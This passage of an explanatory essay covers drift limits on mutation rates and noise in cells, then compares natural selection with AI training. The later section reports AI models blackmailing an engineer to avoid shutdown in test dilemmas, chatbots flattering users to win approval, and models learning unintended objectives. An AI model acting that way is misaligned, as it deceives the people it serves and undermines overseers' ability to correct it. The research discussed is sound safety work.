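If a typical improvement lowered the rate by only 1 percent, every barrier would be ten times higher. The human and mouse rates would then be within a factor of five of their barriers, but the microbial rates would still be hundreds or thousands of times above theirs.

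Liu and Zhang also tested the hypothesis in yeast. They disabled a repair gene to speed up mutation and let 96 lines accumulate mutations for about 1,500 generations, repeatedly restarting each line from one cell so that selection had little effect. Then they restored the gene and measured mutation rates. If the starting strain's rate were near a drift barrier, almost every change should raise it. Of 44 usable lines, 19 had a higher rate than the starting strain, but 13 had a lower one, ten of them by at least half. Natural yeast strains also differ in mutation rate far less than they would without selection. Liu and Zhang conclude that selection keeps the rate from falling as well as from rising.

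The most likely reason is that greater accuracy has drawbacks. Proofreading takes energy and time, and researchers have found a direct trade-off between the speed and accuracy of copying in several viruses. Changes that lower the mutation rate can also have unrelated side effects. Deleting the yeast gene *PSP2* lowered the rate by 42 percent, but it also slows growth in some media and impairs autophagy, in which cells recycle their own parts. Green, Richards and colleagues deleted ten related *E. coli* genes, one at a time, in *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* (2025), and four of the deletions lowered the mutation rate. The best-studied deletion, of *nudJ*, cut the rate up to sixfold without slowing growth, but dense cultures of the mutant reached a lower final density.

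Selection can keep a gene that raises the mutation rate if losing it slows growth slightly. Losing *PSP2* would spare a diploid yeast cell about 0.0014 mutations per generation, which would raise fitness by at most 0.14 percent. That is 14,000 times 1/*N*<sub>e</sub>, so drift can't explain why yeast keeps the gene, but a 0.2 percent growth penalty for losing it could.

Within vertebrates the pattern is less clear. de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, report that mutation rates per generation vary about tenfold across animals, while generation times vary a thousandfold. The Atlantic herring has a very large population and an unusually low mutation rate, as the hypothesis predicts. But *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring* notes that the herring's population has fluctuated and that cold water may also slow mutation.

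Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2024), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, suggest that generation time also affects how low selection can push the mutation rate. A mutator that adds mutations every year to the cells that make sperm or eggs does more harm in a species that reproduces late, so the barrier for the yearly rate depends on *N*<sub>e</sub> multiplied by the generation time. With the population sizes in the table and generations of half a year for mice and 27 years for humans, this product is about five times as large in humans. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the yearly rate in these cells in humans is about a fifth of that in mice. The inputs are rough, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows that a small population need not have poor DNA repair.

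Drift remains a plausible limit on how low mutation rates can fall in animals. In yeast and bacteria, the drawbacks of greater accuracy probably stop the decline well before drift would.

### When does selection favour noise?

Regulation also varies by chance, and genes influence how much. In *Wanted*, Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026) treat both mutation and molecular noise as random changes whose size can evolve. In their model, fitness falls with the square of a trait's distance from its best value. Without noise, a cell type 2 units from the best value loses 4 units of fitness. If noise moves half the cells one unit closer and half one unit further away, their losses become 1 and 9, and the average loss rises to 5. In this model, noise lowers average fitness wherever the type starts.

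For a population already at its best value, every deviation is harmful, so selection should reduce noise until it reaches the drift barrier. The loss grows with the square of the noise, so a population 10,000 times as large could reduce noise 100 times further if quieter regulation took no extra resources. But under the fourth-root bound described earlier, that reduction would take 100 million times as many signalling events, and the burden of making signal molecules would probably stop the improvement before drift did.

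When a trait is away from its best value, noise also produces some unusually fit individuals. If their descendants inherit the deviation, these individuals multiply and the noisy gene variant spreads with them. Whether this outweighs the average harm depends on population size. In a small population, the variant spreads or disappears by drift. In a moderately large one, beneficial deviations are too rare to offset the harm, and selection removes the variant. In a very large one, they occur often enough that selection can favour more noise.

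Suppose that 1 percent of a population are mutators and that one mutator in ten million acquires a strongly helpful mutation per generation. Over 250 generations, a population of 10,000 would produce an average of 0.0025 such mutants, and a population of 100 million would produce 25. Liu and Zhang cite an experiment in which a yeast mutator overtook the normal strain within about 250 generations in large cultures but not in small ones. Mutators also took over in the part of Wei and colleagues' experiment where *E. coli* received fresh food only every ten days. The average mutation rate in that part rose 121-fold, and the researchers detected the mutators in four populations within 100 generations.

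The effect should be much weaker for noise in protein levels, because dilution and breakdown soon erase an unusual level, so descendants inherit little of the advantage. But noise can also be directly beneficial where the fitness curve bends upwards, even if nothing is inherited. That may be why more variable expression helped yeast when its average expression was far from the best level. Weinreich and colleagues haven't yet calculated how much noise would be best but plan simulations to find out.

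### Selection for robustness to mutation

A lineage can also reduce the harm from mutations by tolerating them better. The self-replicating programs mentioned earlier evolved this tolerance at high mutation rates, even when it slowed their reproduction. Claus Wilke and colleagues called this effect "survival of the flattest" in 2001. The name comes from picturing fitness as the height of a landscape, where a robust type sits on a broad plateau and a fragile one on a narrow peak.

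Suppose a fast type reproduces 1.5 times as quickly as a robust one, but 90 percent of mutations are lethal in the fast type and only 30 percent in the robust type. With *U* mutations per genome per generation, the fast type grows in proportion to 1.5 × *e*<sup>−0.9*U*</sup> and the robust type in proportion to *e*<sup>−0.3*U*</sup>. The robust type wins only if *U* is above about 0.68. The population must also be large enough to contain many mutants at once, or differences in how well types tolerate mutation will rarely matter.

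Some RNA viruses mutate that fast, but bacteria don't. *E. coli* has about 0.0008 mutations per functional genome per generation, so even complete immunity to mutation would raise its fitness by less than 0.1 percent. Protecting one gene out of 4,000 would raise fitness by about two parts in ten million. With an *N*<sub>e</sub> of 400 million, selection could act on that advantage if the protection didn't lower fitness in other ways. But if the protection took up just 0.001 percent of the cell's protein, the fitness loss would be about 100 times the gain under the two-for-one rule. This supports Lehner's view that robustness to mutation is mostly a by-product of coping with other disturbances.

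### Imperfect or hedged?

When a cell performs below its best in its usual condition, the size of the shortfall helps distinguish a hedged design from an imperfect one. In *E. coli*, the flaws that persist through drift are mainly those that each lower fitness by less than about 2.5 parts per billion. A million such flaws would lower fitness by no more than about a quarter of a percent. If a single common mutation speeds up growth by 1 percent or more, as some mutations affecting RpoS do, drift can't explain why normal cells lack it. The mutation probably does harm in other conditions that the lineage meets, or laboratory conditions favor a trait that natural conditions don't.

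Smaller shortfalls need other tests. Removing a flaw left by drift should do no harm in any condition the lineage meets, whereas removing a hedge should do harm in some. Related species with larger effective populations should also tend to have fewer such flaws.

Experiments can miss the fitness losses that would reveal a hedge. Even the careful competitions mentioned earlier measured yeast fitness only to within about 0.2 percent, which is 20,000 times 1/*N*<sub>e</sub> for yeast. An improvement that shows no drawback in any condition tested could still have one large enough for selection to have kept it out.

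## How far does natural selection resemble the training of AI systems?

Natural selection improves cells by keeping random changes that help them multiply, though genetic drift limits how well it can do this. Developers also build AI systems through a long series of small changes that tend to improve a score. Some researchers use evolution as a guide to how these systems will turn out, while others think the two processes are too different for that.

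Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit added to one parameter and falls by 1 for each unit added to another. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.01, the first parameter goes down by 0.02 and the second goes up by 0.01. The computer then recalculates how each parameter affects the loss and repeats the step.

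In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A chatbot, for instance, may receive a higher reward when people approve of its answer.

Like selection, these methods repeat changes that favour higher scores, and none of them looks ahead.

### Random mutation as gradient descent

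The resemblance can be exact in a simple case. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network that changes by mutation:

1. Add a small random number to every parameter.
2. Calculate the new loss.
3. Keep the change if the loss has not risen. If it has risen by Δ, keep the change with probability *e*<sup>−βΔ</sup>, and otherwise undo it.

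A larger β makes the rule stricter. If the mutations are small, with standard deviation σ, the parameters move on average as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Random noise is added to this average movement. In a simulated network with 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 mutating runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent.

The proof assumes that the parameters alone determine the loss, and it covers only one network at a time. Whitelam and colleagues point out that schemes in which networks in a population interact, or mutations change a network's layout, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

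A natural population most resembles the scheme of Whitelam and colleagues when mutations spread through it one at a time. Under their rule, an improvement of size Δ is *e*<sup>βΔ</sup> times as likely to be kept as the change that reverses it. The same ratio for a helpful mutation in a population is *e*<sup>2*N*<sub>e</sub>*s*</sup>, so β corresponds to twice the effective population size. This parallel is an inference from the two formulas, and Whitelam and colleagues don't derive it.

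Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes populations and single networks with one equation:

change in the average parameters = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

Here *f* is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and *M* sets how far the parameters move for a given slope. The term *b* covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In biology, the parameters are traits, and *M* contains their variances and covariances in the population.

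Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and relative fitness rises by 0.1 for each unit of the first trait but doesn't depend on the second. Selection then raises the first trait by 0.1. It also raises the second by 0.05, but only because the two are correlated. Gradient descent with the same slopes and a learning rate of 1 would change only the first trait. If every member of the population had the same value for the first trait, selection couldn't change it, but gradient descent still could.

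Frank derives the equation by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, and says it is not an empirical hypothesis. So no experiment could contradict it, and it doesn't imply that selection and gradient descent produce similar designs.

### Can evolution prepare for environments it hasn't met?

A trained network is useful only if it generalises, meaning it also does well on inputs that weren't in its training data. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) used ideas from machine learning to predict when evolution would generalise in a similar way. They simulated a network of genes that controls how an insect-like body develops. There were eight body forms, all built from the same kinds of parts, and each suited a different environment. The population evolved in only three of these environments, alternating among them.

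| Environment changed every | Forms that development came to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three environments exactly |
| 40,000 generations | The three forms that selection had favoured and, less often, three new ones |
| 2 million generations | The first two forms that selection had favoured |
| 4 million generations | Only the first |

Very fast changes led to a hedged design and very slow ones to a specialist. No rate of change led to all eight forms. At intermediate rates, the match to the five unseen environments improved and then got worse, while the match to the three familiar ones kept improving. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting.

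Adding random noise to the environments delayed the over-fitting. A penalty on strong connections between genes held it off, but development still favoured the familiar forms. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked much better, and development then produced all eight forms. But if the penalty was too heavy, the population learned nothing.

Generalisation in this study means that development readily produces new forms for selection to act on. A lineage with this ability adapts quickly to a new environment, but individual members may still do badly there. The unseen environments also required only new combinations of familiar parts. The results therefore only weakly support a broader claim in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) that selection on how an organism develops is equivalent to a kind of reinforcement learning.

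An AI system given many tasks in quick succession won't necessarily show the compromise seen under fast environmental changes. The simulated organisms received no signal of which environment they were in, whereas a network's input usually indicates which task it faces. This inference assumes that the network is like a cell with a sensor, which can respond to each condition separately.

### What the differences mean for hedging

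Natural selection and AI training differ in ways that could affect whether a system keeps abilities it seldom uses, or gives up some average performance to avoid disasters. Except where a source is named, these effects are inferred from how the two processes work.

Gradient descent is far more efficient than random mutation. When Whitelam and colleagues' rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss, a proposed mutation to a network with *N* parameters covers a distance of about σ√*N*, but the average progress down the slope is only 0.4σ. That is about 0.5 percent of the distance for 7,489 parameters and 0.001 percent for a billion. The *lac* operon populations may have failed to evolve a better switch because the right mutations were too rare. A network trained by gradient descent is less likely to lack a useful response for that reason, if its training includes the conditions where the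 response helps.

Unused abilities should also disappear differently in training than in evolution. In bacteria with high mutation rates, they decayed because random mutations damaged them. Gradient descent leaves a parameter alone if changing it wouldn't affect the loss, so a network should lose an old ability mainly when a new task changes parameters that both tasks use. That resembles antagonistic pleiotropy. A penalty on parameter size is an exception, because it gradually shrinks unused parameters.

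Dropping an ability also benefits a network less than it benefits a cell. *E. coli*'s standby protein may slow its growth by about a quarter, and a cell that stops making it can outgrow its neighbours. Developers normally fix a network's size before training, and in an ordinary network every parameter takes the same computing power whether or not it contributes anything. Tasks still compete for training time, however.

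Developers usually use most of a computing budget to train one large network. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes this as the best way known to gain abilities from a fixed budget, and contrasts it with splitting the budget among millions of tiny models. A single network can't hedge as a bacterial population does, by keeping some members dormant. Even if developers release thousands of copies, all have the same parameters, so an input that makes one fail is likely to make the others fail too.

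The resemblance also depends on what training rewards. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), reinforcement learning generally aims to maximize the expected, or average, total reward. Long-run population growth depends instead on the geometric mean, which is zero if a single bad period kills everyone. In the earlier example of dormant bacteria, a system rewarded for the growth factor in each round would let every cell grow, although the population would be certain to die out. If the reward were the logarithm of the growth factor, the system would keep 30 percent of the cells dormant. A fixed penalty for extinction wouldn't have the same effect, because the system could avoid it by keeping just 1 percent of the cells dormant, with almost no loss of average growth.

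A disaster during training merely lowers the score, and the network can then learn to avoid it. An extinct lineage learns nothing.

Developers can choose a score that favours hedging, but nobody chooses what counts as fitness. For this reason, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to treating evolution as if it had a goal that humans fail to pursue. Fitness also includes only benefits that have already occurred, whereas developers can put a rare emergency into the training data as often as they like before a real one happens. They can also leave something important out of the score, and training will then not select for it.

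Noise in training is easier to control than drift. Frank explains that standard training estimates the slopes from a batch of examples. Quadrupling the number of random examples in a batch halves the error in the estimate. Developers can use larger batches or smaller steps at any time, but a species can't choose its effective population size, so training has no fixed counterpart to the drift barrier.

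Noise might also make a network more robust to changes in its own parameters. Under the rule of Whitelam and colleagues, with β finite, a network eventually spends time at each setting in proportion to *e*<sup>−β × loss</sup>. If two valleys are equally deep but one is ten times as wide in each of two directions, the network spends 100 times as long in the wide one, where a small change in its parameters does less harm. High mutation rates similarly favour tolerance to mutation. But the noise from batches has a different pattern from the noise in this rule, and a wide valley doesn't guarantee good performance on new inputs.

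Finally, developers can test a network during training, change the data or go back to an earlier version. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a network for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection. Breeders can select for steadiness as well as yield, but only if they notice differences in steadiness.

### The dispute over the evolution analogy

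Hubinger and colleagues compare training with human evolution to explain a risk in training AI systems. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that do well by its own objective. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and it could produce a network that is also an optimiser but has a different objective. Evolution did roughly this when it produced human brains. It selected people for leaving descendants, yet people pursue other aims and sometimes decide to have no children.

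Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The program would score the same in training whether it had learned to seek doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a program that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors. They offer evolution only as an "evocative analogy", and to some extent as proof that such a mismatch can happen, and they don't expect the comparison to withstand close scrutiny.

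Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the comparison more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI with current methods would lead to human extinction. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that selection gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts rather than a plan to survive the winter because the urge was much easier to reach by small steps. Human taste is a similar shortcut. Sweetness once went with nutrition, but people have since invented foods that taste better than anything their ancestors ate and are bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent will also settle on whatever mechanism improves the score soonest, and that these mechanisms will stop matching the developers' intentions once an AI system has more options.

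Their evidence from AI itself is that chatbots flatter users, sometimes harmfully. Training on human approval rewards a chatbot when people say it helped them, whether or not it did. A chatbot that flatters people into approving may therefore be pursuing exactly what its training rewarded. In that case, the developers chose the wrong score, which is a different failure from a chatbot learning the wrong objective from the right score. So the example is better evidence that rewards are hard to specify than that AI systems repeat what happened with human taste. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the more general criticism that the book's main argument isn't rooted in evidence.

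Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that natural selection had to fit its instructions for a brain into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. They think this makes AI systems less likely to become kind. With so little room in the genome, the simplest way for selection to produce people who seemed to be good friends was to produce people who really were. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without real friendliness. If they are right, these differences weaken the analogy but don't make their conclusion more hopeful.

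Critics say the analogy compares the wrong things. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, disputes that automatic search will do most of the designing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Automatic search suits programs that are very complicated but quick to run, such as image recognisers. But learning algorithms follow fairly simple principles and take enormous computing power to run, so people design them. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning with the training of a network.

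Byrnes also expected that AGI would have to keep learning while it worked, unlike GPT-3, a language model of the time. Trained networks can now carry out long tasks on their own, which makes that part of the forecast less convincing. Byrnes had "no idea" which route to AGI would be safer and expected hard problems with learned objectives on both.

Pope makes the strongest objection, which is that evolution shaped human behaviour only indirectly, through a learning process that starts afresh in every child and does nearly all of the training. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years of a generation, while evolution changes the genome once. People today are therefore a new training run on new data, not a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one. A person who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it, so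 this preference isn't like a trained network's failure on an unfamiliar input.

Pope uses the same point against the "sharp left turn", a feared jump in AI abilities that methods of controlling AI would not keep up with. Human abilities took off when culture let each generation pass on learning that had previously been lost at death. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI training has no comparable loss of learning that could be fixed to produce a similar jump. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply, for instance if AI systems do AI research, but for reasons unrelated to evolution.

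Pope argued in 2022 that selection could not have made people value the spread of their genes, because no ancestral human had that concept and so none could differ in how much they cared about it. A language model, in contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what its developers want.

These objections seriously weaken the inference from human evolution to how far AI systems will depart from their training. They don't solve the red-door problem, because it depends only on two objectives earning the same score in training. Comparing AI training to learning within a lifetime, as Byrnes and Pope prefer, doesn't solve it either. Most people would refuse a device that stimulated their brain's reward circuits if using it harmed someone they love, so they don't simply pursue the reward that trained them.

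### Narrow and broad effects of training

Experiments on AI systems are better evidence of how training generalises than any analogy. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Earlier tests had put AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the models sometimes did. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, and the researchers concluded that this training didn't carry over well to situations where the model acts on its own.

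Claude Sonnet 4 then received different kinds of extra training. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over three such tests. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more explanation of the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
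| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the best training on similar dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though in these examples the user, not the AI, had to make the decision. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automatic check for misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

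The quality of the examples mattered at least as much as how far they were from the test, so breadth alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When they left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

Other kinds of training also had broad effects. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of software tools to chat exercises that didn't need them helped slightly. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand why these methods work, and that their tests can't rule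 out harmful behaviour in other situations.

The most direct training, which used examples of good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the tests, had a much narrower effect. It reduced misbehaviour in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found no reduction on separate automatic checks.

Training on the test dilemmas only partly resembles a narrowly tuned optimum. The model trained this way mainly failed to improve in other settings, which doesn't show that improving on the dilemmas made its behaviour worse elsewhere. The advice training wasn't a hedge either, because it didn't reduce performance on the original tests.

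### What microbes can suggest about AI

One of Pope's objections to the human case does not apply to bacteria. Selection acts on the connection strengths in a bacterium's regulatory circuits without a lifetime of learning in between, much as gradient descent acts on a network's parameters. Experiments on microbes may therefore be a better source of ideas about training than human history, although this too is an inference.

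Yeast mutants that are almost equally fit in the environment where they evolved can differ greatly in fitness in salty medium. Two networks with the same training score might likewise differ on unfamiliar inputs, so the score is a poor basis for choosing between them. Some of the yeast's early gains in other environments later turned into losses. A test of a network's unrelated abilities halfway through training could miss a similar reversal, which is a reason to test more than once.

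The biology can't establish how likely an AI system is to acquire an objective that its developers didn't intend. Bacteria don't form plans, so nothing in their evolution corresponds to a network that searches for ways to reach a goal. The numbers don't apply to AI training either, because the two-for-one rule for useless protein depends on how cells divide up their protein, and the drift barrier depends on reproduction in a finite population. A hard limit such as Bode's theorem does apply to any AI controller that meets its assumptions, but engineers can show that from the mathematics alone.

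Developers could test whether preparing a network for a rare emergency makes it worse at its usual task. They could train copies of one network from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing, and vary how often the emergency appears in the data. If the copies that handled the emergency best did slightly worse in ordinary conditions, and the loss was smaller in a larger network, the trade-off would come from limited capacity, much as a cell's comes from limited protein. If those copies did just as well as the others in ordinary conditions, there would be no trade-off, and a network that couldn't handle the emergency would only have lacked the right training.
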